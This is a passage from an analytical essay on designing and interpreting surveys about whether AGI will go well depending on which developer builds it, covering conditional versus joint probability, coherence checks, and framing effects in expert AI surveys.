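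The question about luck still differs from one about a real decision. A government could give one laboratory the only licence to develop AGI, which would make that laboratory the likely builder but might also end the race. If the licence turned every racing world into a careful one and A always won, the chance of a good outcome in the example would be 90% instead of 70%. FutureSearch points out that a decision has no single causal forecast until the forecaster knows which consequences to count. The company asks its own forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to let everybody else react realistically. It finds that this works when one identifiable person will decide soon, has supplied the context and can't easily reverse the decision. It bases that claim on its own observation of the forecasts and gives no experimental comparison.

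"Who should build AGI?" doesn't meet most of those conditions, but a question about a narrower choice can. An organiser interested in policy could ask: "The government will decide next month whether to give Laboratory A the only licence to develop AGI. Other developers and countries will react as you would expect. How likely is a net positive outcome if the government grants the licence, and how likely if it doesn't?"

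Engineers and philanthropists can help a laboratory, but they can't make it win, and the value of their help depends on the worlds in which it changes who wins. In the example, raising A's chance of winning by 10 points in racing worlds alone would raise the overall probability of a good outcome by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 points. The same increase in careful worlds alone would raise it by 1 point. Even with a correct causal answer for each developer, a donor wouldn't know whether her money would raise A's chances in racing worlds or careful ones.

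## Do respondents answer the conditional question, and do their answers agree with each other?

Respondents may not answer a question as a supposition even when it is worded as one. One commenter asked Kran whether to enter the joint probability (25%) or the conditional probability (50%), and anyone who filled in the form without reading Kran's reply had to guess.

A respondent can also reverse the question and estimate how likely it is that a company built AGI, given that things went well. The earlier respondent who imagined 100 futures with AGI would give different answers to these two questions.

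| Question | Company | State | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If this developer builds AGI, how likely is a good outcome? | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| How likely is it that this developer builds AGI and the outcome is good? | 35% | 6% | 41% |
| If the outcome is good, how likely is it that this developer built AGI? | 85% | 15% | 100% |

All three rows express the same beliefs.

### Experiments on "if"

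A pack of 37 cards has one yellow circle, four yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. Someone draws a card. How likely is it that "if the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it"? *Conditionals and conditional probability* (Evans, Handley and Over, 2003) reports three experiments with questions of this kind. The conditional probability, which considers only the yellow cards, is 1/5, or 20%. The joint probability of drawing a yellow circle is 1/37, or about 3%. Under elementary logic, the statement is true of every card except a yellow diamond, so its probability is 33/37, or 89%. The results ruled out this last reading. Half the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the joint probability.

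Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of "If"*, separated the conditional and joint readings with an imaginary set of 2,000 cards, each printed with an A or a B in red or blue. The statement was "If a card has an A, then it is red". One version of the set had 900 red As and 100 blue As, and another had 90 red As and 10 blue As. The conditional probability is 90% in both, but the joint probability that a card has an A and is red falls from 45% to 4.5%. The equivalent in a developer survey would be to make a laboratory ten times less likely to build AGI without changing the probability that its AGI would be net-positive.

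Sixty-one high school students answered every version, and 2,255 people in an internet survey answered one version each. In the internet survey, 52% gave the statement exactly the probability they had given, in a separate question, for a card with an A being red. Another 10% gave it their figure for the joint probability. Only 23% of the students matched the conditional probability, according to a review of such experiments by López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021), *The probability of conditionals*.

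Some people who matched neither figure may have understood the question well. Oberauer and Wilhelm asked how likely the statement was to be true of ten cards drawn at random. With 100 blue As among 2,000 cards, the chance that ten draws include no blue A is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so 90% isn't obviously the right answer.

The separate question is closer to a well-worded survey item, because it told participants that the card had an A and asked how likely it was to be red. Their answers should have depended only on the ratio of red As to blue As, but they were also somewhat higher when red As were more common. So stating the supposition as a fact may not completely stop the developer weight from affecting the answer.

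Other experiments have produced quite different shares of joint answers. In one that López-Astorga and colleagues describe, Paolo takes two cards at random from a 3, a 6 and an 8, and participants judge the probability of the statement "If Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3". Half answered 1/3, the joint probability, and 42% answered 1/2, the conditional probability. *Understanding Conditionals in the East* (Nakamura, Shao and colleagues, 2018) reports a French experiment with black and white chips in which more than 60% gave the conditional probability and about 15% the joint one.

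### Would AI safety researchers make the same mistake?

Judging cards is a poor model for judging AGI, because nobody can count the possible futures. Nakamura and colleagues report that people never give the joint probability when they judge everyday statements such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded". Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues also found in *The probability of causal conditionals* that the conditional probability accounted for people's judgements of statements about real causes and effects.

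López-Astorga and colleagues are less sure. They reanalyzed the raw data from a study by Singmann and colleagues, *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, in which participants judged statements such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". On average, 1.9 of each participant's three answers were closer to their own conditional probability and 1.1 were closer to their joint probability. This is a loose standard, because when someone thinks the condition is very likely, the two probabilities are nearly equal and a small error can change which one an answer is closer to.

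The disagreement is partly theoretical. López-Astorga and colleagues believe that people reason by picturing possibilities, and that when they judge quickly, they picture only the case where both halves of the statement are true, so they give the joint probability. Their opponents think that "if" expresses a conditional probability and that joint-probability answers are mistakes. Both sides accept that the conditional probability is the correct answer and that many people in the card experiments didn't give it.

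AI safety researchers are probably more likely than the average participant to answer the conditional question. In *Thinking about conditionals*, Evans, Handley and colleagues gave 120 people three reasoning tasks to find out whether the two kinds of answer reflect differences in general intelligence. Nakamura and colleagues cite this line of work as showing that people who give conditional answers have higher cognitive ability. Practice also helps, as in an experiment with dice where the share of conditional answers rose from around 40% at the start to around 80% by the end. A survey with two or three developer items gives respondents little chance to practise.

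Wording matters as well. Participants in the experiment with Paolo's cards thought aloud about the question "What's the probability that if Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3?" and immediately rephrased it as "If Paolo has the 8, then what's the probability that he has the 3?" The second version puts the supposition outside the question, so it is harder to read as a joint probability. Kran's revised form instead presented its item on AGI "today" as a complete "if" statement and asked for the odds that the statement was true, much as the card experiments did. Zhao and colleagues (2009) treat judging a conditional probability and interpreting an "if" statement as separate matters, and a survey organiser needs only the conditional probability.

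A complete "if" statement such as "If a state builds AGI, the outcome will be good" can also sound like praise for states. A respondent who thinks a state would make things worse might reject it more firmly than her conditional probability of, say, 20% would justify. López-Astorga and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's answers tended to match the conditional probability when the condition made the result more likely, but matched it less well when the condition made the result less likely or had no effect on it.

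Asking for a bet may not help either. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the French experiment with 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students, who were more likely than the French participants to take every chip into account, including those that didn't meet the condition. This tendency was strongest when the statement was a bet.

### How to spot a joint answer

If the list of developers is complete, joint answers add up to the overall answer, as 35% and 6% add up to 41%. Coherent conditional answers almost always add up to more than the overall answer, which is their weighted average. A weighted average can't exceed the largest conditional answer, and the sum can't be smaller than the largest, so the two can be equal only in extreme cases, such as when every conditional answer is zero.

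Joint answers therefore usually fail the range test, because the overall answer is higher than each of them. Conditional answers can also fail it if the list of developers is incomplete, but they usually don't add up to the overall answer, as joint answers should. In the earlier example, where the list left out a safer group of developers, the respondent answered 50% for companies and 20% for states, which add up to 70%, but 53% overall.

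Developer weights provide another check. A joint probability can't be larger than the developer's weight, so someone who gives a small laboratory a 1% chance of building AGI and then answers 95% for it can't coherently mean the joint probability. If the answers do look joint, the analyst can estimate the conditional probabilities by dividing by the weights. For states, 0.06/0.30 gives the original 20%. On Kran's form, rounding would have turned 35%, 6% and 41% into 25%, 10% and 50%, so the first two would no longer add up to the third.

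Even a few joint answers can distort a comparison between developers, because they lower the mean most for developers that respondents consider unlikely to win. Suppose ten respondents have identical beliefs but one gives joint answers. For companies, with a weight of 70% and a conditional probability of 50%, the mean falls by 1.5 points. For a laboratory with a weight of 1% and a conditional probability of 95%, it falls by more than 9 points.

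### The reversed question

López-Astorga and colleagues note that people also often infer a conditional probability solely from its converse, for instance by judging how likely a disease is given a symptom from how likely the symptom is given the disease.

Traders in the Manifold market on who would be responsible if AI wiped out humanity answer a reversed question on purpose. As in the earlier example of companies and states, the safer developer can get more of the blame. Bayes' theorem, the rule that connects a conditional probability with its reverse, gives the general relation for any two developers A and B:

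P(A | bad) / P(B | bad) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(bad | A) / P(bad | B)].

A developer's chance of being responsible for an AGI catastrophe is its chance of building AGI first multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it does. If AGI from A would be half as dangerous as AGI from B, but A is three times as likely to build it first, A is 1.5 times as likely to be responsible. The Metaculus forecasters thought Alphabet was 1.9 times as likely as Anthropic to build AGI first. Someone who agreed with them and thought the two companies equally likely to be responsible for a catastrophe would have to believe that AGI from Anthropic would be 1.9 times as dangerous as AGI from Alphabet.

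The market's rules make the comparison with Metaculus less direct. If an AI system designed by another AI causes the extinction, the rules assign responsibility to the organisation that built the last human-designed system in the chain, so a company could be held responsible for a disaster caused by a distant successor of its system. This raises the market's probability for whichever company traders expect to be the first to hand AI research over to its AI.

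The rules also allow several organisations to share responsibility, so the listed figures don't have to total 100%. The earlier total of 365% could in principle be coherent. It would mean that traders expected an average of 3.65 of the listed options to be responsible, because the probabilities of several events add up to the expected number that happen.

These figures are weak evidence, however. OpenAI stood at 24% in an earlier copy of the page, when the market had eight traders, and at 48% when it had nine. Traders also have little financial reason to be accurate, because nobody could collect winnings after human extinction. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets* called markets like these "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play money, mana.

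With better data, an analyst could use Bayes' theorem to turn blame into conditional probabilities. However, an experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, described by López-Astorga and colleagues, suggests that the results would be poor. The 43 participants considered 16 pairs of events, such as terrorists using a nuclear weapon and terrorism declining substantially, both within the next decade. They gave the probability of each event, and of each one given the other. Three of those answers determine the fourth, but the calculated figure had almost no correlation with the one participants gave.

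### Incoherent answers

Khemlani's experiment also tests whether people respect the limits that the condition's probability and a single conditional answer place on the overall answer. In an example from *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, the condition has a probability of 90%, and the result has a probability of 80% if the condition holds. The overall probability must then be at least 72% (90% × 80%), so an answer of 70% is incoherent, but few people would notice without doing the multiplication.

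Participants' answers broke limits of this kind almost a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for answers chosen at random. All but one of the 43 participants broke a limit at least once. People evidently pay some attention to whether their probabilities are consistent, but not enough for a survey organiser to assume that their answers will be coherent.

On 63% of trials, participants seemed to reach their conditional probability by making a small adjustment to their overall probability. They were also quicker to give the conditional probability when they had already given the other two probabilities. If AI safety researchers also make only small adjustments, their answers for different developers will be too close to their overall answer, and the survey will understate how much they think the developer matters.

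Research on choices points to another cause. Suppose a student would book a holiday to celebrate if she passed an exam and to console herself if she failed. She should then be willing to book it before she gets the result. The "sure-thing principle" is that anyone who prefers an option whether or not some event happens should prefer it without knowing. Tversky and Shafir argued in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) that people often violate this principle because they have a different reason for each case and no clear reason when they don't know which case they are in. A close replication with 890 online participants found the effect again in a problem about paying to know the outcome, but not clearly in one about gambling.

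These were choices, so they are only indirect evidence about probabilities, but a developer survey could produce a similar pattern. A respondent might answer 70% for companies because they employ the best safety researchers, and 70% for states because they can shut down their rivals. If asked about AGI in general, she might think of neither reason and answer 50%. Tversky and Shafir found that people satisfied the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would prefer in each case. The respondent might therefore answer 70% overall if she were asked about companies and states first.

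### How much is noise?

People can't report their beliefs precisely, and this alone is enough to explain some of the incoherence in their answers. A respondent who says 60% today might say 55% or 65% tomorrow without having learned anything.

Random error can make a respondent with consistent views fail the range test, especially if her true answers are close together. Suppose she thinks that the developer makes no difference, so her true answers for companies, states and AGI overall are all 50%. If each answer she writes down is off by a few points in either direction, independently of the others, all three are equally likely to end up in the middle. The overall answer will then fall outside the range of the other two in two cases out of three. A respondent whose true answers are 90%, 10% and 50% will almost never fail, because an error of a few points can't move 50% past either of the others.

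Discarding everyone who failed would therefore remove many of the people who think it doesn't matter who builds AGI, and the remaining answers would make developers look more different than the full group believes they are. The size of the discrepancy is more informative than whether someone failed. If someone's overall answer is 3 points outside the range, noise can explain it, but 30 points suggests that she misread something or that the list of developers is incomplete.

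### Adjusting the numbers

Suppose a respondent gives companies a weight of 70% and states a weight of 30%, and answers 50% for companies, 20% for states and 56% overall. She fails the range test because 56% is higher than both of her conditional answers. By her own weights, the overall figure should be 41%, which is 15 points below her answer.

Osherson and Vardi's method for missing answers can also close this gap. If the analyst keeps the respondent's weights fixed and minimises the sum of the squared changes, the overall answer falls by

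0.15 / (1² + 0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.095.

The company answer rises by 0.7 of that amount and the state answer by 0.3 of it. The adjusted answers are about 57% for companies, 23% for states and 47% overall, and they satisfy the law apart from rounding.

A mathematical argument supports this kind of adjustment, and it is easiest to see with joint probabilities. Suppose someone gives 35% to "company and good", 6% to "state and good" and 56% to "good". Only three results are possible: a company builds AGI and it goes well, a state does and it goes well, or it goes badly. If we write 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, the first two numbers add up to the third in every case. The respondent's first two answers fall 0.15 short of the third. The closest probabilities that do add up are 40%, 11% and 51%, and in all three cases they reduce the sum of the squared errors by 0.15²/3, or 0.0075. If AGI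 goes badly, the sum falls from 0.4397 to 0.4322.

The improvement is certain but small, and it applies only to the total. If AGI goes badly, raising "company and good" from 35% to 40% makes that answer worse. The argument also doesn't apply directly to conditional probabilities, because if a state builds AGI, nobody will see how company-built AGI would have turned out.

Adjustment can do harm when the respondent has answered a different question. Suppose the respondent in the table at the start of this section gives her joint probabilities, 35% and 6%, along with her overall 41%. An analyst who mistakes the first two for conditional probabilities and applies the same method will report about 42% for companies, 9% for states and 32% overall. These figures are coherent, but her actual beliefs are 50%, 20% and 41%. The adjustment has made her correct overall figure wrong and hasn't recovered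 the two conditional probabilities. Dividing the joint probabilities by her weights would have recovered them.

Giving more weight to coherent respondents is also risky. Someone who answers 50% to every question can be coherent while knowing nothing about AGI, and someone who has studied every laboratory for years could give incoherent answers by misreading "if". When forecasts are about events in the near future, an analyst can test whether the coherent forecasters are also the accurate ones before favouring them. In a survey about AGI, the outcomes won't be known in time for that test to be useful.

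It is better to ask a respondent about large discrepancies while she still has the form open, as McCaslin and colleagues did, because only she knows whether she gave a joint probability, had another developer in mind or hadn't thought the numbers through. Reminding respondents of the rule can have a large effect. In one experiment that López-Astorga and colleagues review, participants gave probabilities to four cases that should have totalled 100%, but the average total was 207%. When the experimenters told another group that the total should be 100%, the excess disappeared, though that group ranked the four cases in the same order.

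Querying respondents can also push them to change whichever number is easiest to change, so the organiser should save the original answers and let respondents keep them. If it is too late to ask, the analyst should leave the answers as they are in the main results and report how many were incoherent and by how much. Figures adjusted to be coherent are useful for checking whether the comparison between developers still holds, or for calculations that need coherent probabilities.

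## How much do definitions, lists of developers and answer scales change the numbers?

Two respondents can read "if" correctly and give coherent answers but still answer different questions, because each has to decide what counts as AGI and which world to compare the outcome with. The organiser decides which developers to list and which numbers respondents can choose. Some of these decisions barely change the results, while others change them by decades or by a factor of several hundred thousand.

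### Better than what?

"Net positive" could mean better than an empty universe or, perhaps most naturally, better than today. One reader of Kran's post asked him whether a universe without life or consciousness, where nobody suffers, would be net negative or neutral. The reader settled on a third baseline, comparing each future with one in which AGI is forever impossible to build.

Suppose a respondent scores futures on a scale where an empty universe gets 0 and today's world gets 50. She expects a world without AGI to keep improving and reach 65.

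| How AGI turns out | Score | Compared with an empty universe | Compared with today | Compared with a world without AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | 100 | Better | Better | Better |
| Comfortable stagnation | 60 | Better | Better | Worse |
| Extinction | 0 | The same | Worse | Worse |
| Lasting mass suffering | −40 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

In the stagnation case, people are healthier and richer than now, but a small group rules permanently and little improves after that. This outcome is better than today but worse than the world the respondent expects without AGI. Anyone who uses an empty universe as the baseline wouldn't count extinction as a net negative, so an organiser couldn't use their answers to the "net negative" item to estimate extinction risk.

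The baseline can also reverse a comparison between developers. Suppose a respondent thinks AGI from a company has a 50% chance of leading to flourishing, 10% of stagnation and 40% of extinction, and that the chances for a state are 20%, 70% and 10%. She considers stagnation better than today but not better than a world without AGI. Compared with today, the probability of a net-positive outcome is then 60% for a company and 90% for a state. Compared with a world without AGI, it is 50% for a company and 20% for a state.

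Even "a world without AGI" is ambiguous, because nobody knows how that world would go. Her 65 might be the average of two equally likely cases, a peaceful world that scores 95 and a world after a nuclear war that scores 35. Stagnation never counts as net positive if she compares AGI with the average, but it counts half the time if she compares AGI with whichever world would actually have happened (assuming that how AGI turns out is independent of which world that is). Under the second comparison, the company's figure is 50% + 5% and the state's is 20% + 35%, so both are 55%.

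Answers also depend on the place and period a question covers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about surveys of AI researchers, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. An expert could expect that and still think humanity's long-run prospects are poor.

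### What counts as AGI, and does it exist already?

Kran's revised form had items about transformative AI, defined as AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, next to one about AGI. A reader warned that people would confuse the two, and said their own answers were very different between them. The reader also pointed out that computers have arguably already changed society that much.

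The reader gave the example of someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that an existing system already counts as transformative AI, and a 20% chance that one will arrive within 80 years if none does yet. Her probability for the 80-year date is 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.2), or 52%, and for any earlier date it is between 40% and 52%. On Kran's scale, all of these become 50%. An analyst who saw 50% for every date would think she expected transformative AI either immediately or never. The reader suggested adding a separate row for "already exists".

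In 2022 this was a problem for transformative AI, and it now affects AGI as well. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Many researchers evidently disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in the first nine days of October. Of those polled, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

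The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. This fairly ordinary definition didn't settle what counts as AGI. Only 19.4% said that current methods are enough to reach AGI, fewer than said that AGI exists. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least three said that AGI exists but did not say that current methods are enough to build it.

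A respondent who thinks Astra is AGI believes that a company has already built AGI first. Her developer weight for companies is therefore 100%, and her overall answer should equal her answer for companies. If a question begins "Suppose you learn that a state was the first to build AGI", she has to condition on something she thinks is false. She can answer it only on the causal reading, by imagining a past in which a state built AGI first.

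She would also be judging a system that people already use, while her colleagues would have to imagine one. Suppose 23 of 103 respondents have Astra in mind and answer 80% for companies, and the other 80 answer 50%. The mean is about 57% instead of 50% because respondents disagree about what "AGI" means. If those 23 people also skip the item about states, the means for companies and states come from different groups.

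### Tasks and occupations

The best measurements of how much a definition can change answers come from a survey of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts, a research project, has run the survey four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. It writes several versions of some questions and gives each respondent one at random. The groups therefore differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question.

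Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with the previous one. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each event a 50% chance.

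| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the researchers don't know why the difference between tasks and occupations is so large, but they think the definitions and the framing of the questions may each explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also lists framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys.

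News reports usually give only the earlier date, and AI Impacts has encouraged this to some extent. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it gives 2059 as the combined forecast and admits that leaving out the question about occupations biases this forecast.

A 56-year difference in when respondents expect AGI is long enough to change how they judge developers. A respondent who pictures AGI in 2042 will probably think of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as they are now. If she pictures it in 2098, she has little reason to prefer one to another, because all three may have closed or changed beyond recognition by then. Two organisers could therefore give the same people the same list of laboratories and get different weights and different conditional answers, only because one defined AGI by tasks and the other by occupations.

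### Good, bad and extinct

The AI Impacts surveys also contain an alternative to "net positive". Respondents suppose that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from the first survey: 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for more or less neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. (They add up to only 80% because they are medians.)

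An organiser could ask for the same five numbers for each developer. These would distinguish a modest improvement from a golden age and show how much of a respondent's probability lies near the line between net positive and not net positive. Suppose she gives the five outcomes, from best to worst, 25%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the form had offered only "net positive" and "not net positive", her answer for "net positive" could have been anything from 55% to 75%, depending on how she counted the neutral 20%.

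The Cybernews poll used similar categories, but each person chose just one. Playtech reports that 48.5% of respondents expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run. That figure is a share of people, so a respondent who thought a good outcome was 51% likely would have counted the same as one who thought it was 99% likely.

AI Impacts asks about extinction in several ways. Kauk (2026) quotes the general version in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and also put it to 241 language models. The question is how likely progress in AI is to wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Another version added a limit of 100 years, and a third was about extinction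 caused by people's inability to control AI.

The medians for all three versions were 5% or 10%, and the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%. AI Impacts concludes that the finding is robust to the wording. That is fair for these versions, which changed the answers much less than the switch from tasks to occupations did.

The answers don't fit together perfectly, though. "Extremely bad" ought to cover extinction and more besides, so at least as many people should give it a 10% chance. The 2023 paper found the reverse, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. Only 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%, but between 41.2% and 51.4% gave that much to extinction or disempowerment, depending on the version. (The paper's phrase for the second group is "greater than 10 percent", but a median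 of 10% fits only "at least".)

A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition* noted that answers like these would be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment is good. A simpler explanation may be that respondents took the example literally, reserved "extremely bad" for extinction and counted disempowerment as merely bad. Either way, an organiser can't assume that "not net positive" includes every future in which people lose control.

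The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 survey, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When many people choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, the median can jump from one to the other after only a few change their minds. In the three versions of the 2024 question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%.

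Critics have also objected to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing inflates the danger. There is some evidence that people seldom raise the subject unprompted. A separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. But, as Portfolio points out, someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about other things day to day.

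### Percentages and odds

All these versions asked for percentages. AI Impacts discusses the concern that people who rarely think in probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller, such as 0.01% or 0.000001%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction in two formats. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave odds of "1 in X", with some rare events as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is roughly 750,000 times lower.

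Two things changed at once, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the odds from that of the examples. Someone who has just read how rarely lightning kills people may well choose a similarly small number. The lower figure isn't obviously the sincere one, either. Many respondents probably had no definite number in mind and were influenced by the wording and format of the question. A percentage scale also suggests an answer, since the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, although the median was around 15%.

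AI safety researchers have thought about these risks for longer, and nobody seems to have run the same test on them. The format should matter less for answers near the middle of the scale, because people read "2 in 5" and 40% in much the same way. It could matter a lot for a developer with a small weight. A respondent who can't tell whether a charity's chance of building AGI is 1% or 1 in 10,000 will write whichever the format makes easier, and any calculation that divides by that weight will change by a factor of 100.

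### A question about three scenarios

Another dispute concerned the answer options in an expert survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from experts, people with outstanding forecasting records and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is widely useful as an assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

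A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that even the slow scenario described systems that could largely automate the work of a research assistant or a software engineer. People who expected much less had no option that matched their view, and the choices might have made fast progress seem normal.

Someone who had recommended a large grant to the institute replied that the question asked for the best match, so those people could choose "slow". He added that experts gave that scenario only 28%, so most of them can't have found it wildly ambitious, and that a strong framing effect would have made their answers visibly clash with those elsewhere in the survey. The critic answered that if "slow" had received 95%, a defender could have said that respondents saw through the framing, so the 28% isn't evidence against a framing effect.

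The critic is right about the 28%. The comparison with other answers is a better argument, because a conflict would have been evidence against the survey, but the critic found the questions hard to compare one to one. Giving half the panel a version with a fourth scenario would have settled the issue.

The critic also noticed that the question asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario matched best, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose a forecaster is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of her colleagues to wrongly vote for "rapid". She should answer 20% for rapid, although she gives it almost no chance of being the right description. One participant admitted in the discussion that he had misread the question, and the institute's own report had presented the answers as probabilities. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing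 LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting this. The report now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

If a survey about AGI developers asked respondents to predict a panel's vote, the answers would be forecasts of opinion and couldn't be used as the respondents' own probabilities in the law of total probability. An organiser might still want to ask such a question because a panel's vote, unlike AGI's long-run effect, can be checked.

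### Naming the developers

A list of developers has to be complete for the answers to be consistent with each other. But two complete lists can still produce different answers, because people give more probability to possibilities that are named explicitly.

Tversky and Koehler set out this idea in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

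support for A / (support for A + support for B).

Breaking a description into parts usually raises the total probability people assign to it, because the parts remind them of cases they had overlooked and make the others more vivid. In one experiment, students estimated, on average, a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same deaths.

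In a developer survey, the way the list divides developers would mostly affect the weights. Suppose a respondent's support for "a company" is 6 and for "a state" is 4, so she gives companies 60%. The organiser then replaces "a company" with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and "another company", and her support for these is 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. These add up to 9, so companies now get 9/13, or 69%. If her conditional answers are 50% for companies and 20% for states, the overall probability calculated from her weights rises from 38% to about 41%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. The organiser could have raised the weight for states by listing the United States, China and the United Kingdom separately.

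The description of the outcome can also change the numbers. Respondents will probably give a higher probability that AGI goes badly if the question first mentions accidents, wars, coups and engineered pandemics than if it mentions none of them. A survey that lists more dangers for states than for companies would therefore probably bias the comparison against states.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reported five studies in which people's probabilities were too close to equal shares of 100%. Fox and Clemen suggested that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the options, then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, so AI safety researchers probably would too.

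A simple model shows what this could do. Suppose a respondent believes that a company has a 90% chance of building AGI first and a state has 10%, but moves only 60% of the way from equal shares to her real belief. With two options, she starts at 50% for the state and ends at

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 26%.

If the list has four companies and a state, equal shares are 20% each, and she gives the state a weight of (0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 20%), or 14%. The state's weight has nearly halved because the organiser listed more companies.

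Conditional answers for different developers don't have to add up to 100%, so the number of developers listed shouldn't affect them in this way. But each question still divides the outcome into "net positive" and "not net positive", so the starting point is an equal split of 50%. In the same model, a respondent who believes the probability is 90% for one laboratory and 30% for another would answer 74% and 38%, which reduces the gap between them from 60 points to 36. With five outcome categories, the starting point would be 40% for the two good categories combined.

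### Together or one at a time

Christopher Hsee's experiments suggest that it also matters whether respondents see the developers side by side. In a 1996 paper on the "evaluability hypothesis", he described two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more on average for the first ($24 compared with $20), while people who saw both offered more for the second ($27 compared with $19).

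Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, so when people see only one dictionary, the cover determines how much they will pay. When they see both, they notice that one has twice as many entries.

Something similar could happen with laboratories. A recent scandal, like a torn cover, is easy to judge alone, but a board structure or the number of safety researchers is harder to judge without a rival to compare. A laboratory with a scandal and a large safety team might therefore be rated lower than its rival when each respondent sees only one laboratory, but higher when respondents see both.

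A laboratory's rating could also depend on which other organisations appear with it. In the 2019 trust survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, each respondent rated five organisations drawn at random. One person might have rated OpenAI after the United Nations, and another after a national military. Because the draw was random, these effects shouldn't favour any particular organisation, but they make individual scores noisier.

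Hsee studied prices and preferences, so his results don't show which format gives better probabilities. Seeing two laboratories together is closer to the real decision for someone choosing between them, and it lets respondents notice when their answers are inconsistent. But respondents who see seven laboratories on one page may infer that the laboratories ought to differ, and those who think the developer hardly matters might invent small differences to be helpful. To detect this, an organiser could show a randomly chosen group of respondents only one laboratory each. If the laboratories' means were much further apart among respondents who saw all seven, seeing them together would be the likely cause.

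### The gaps in the scale

Kran's respondents had to pick the nearest of seven options: under 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and over 99%.

The widest gaps between answer options are from 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75%. Rounding to the nearest option can therefore change an answer by at most 12.5 points, as it does for someone whose probability is 37.5%. But rounding can move two respondents' answers in opposite directions. A respondent at 37% has to choose 25%, and one at 38% has to choose 50%, so a difference of 1 point becomes 25 points.

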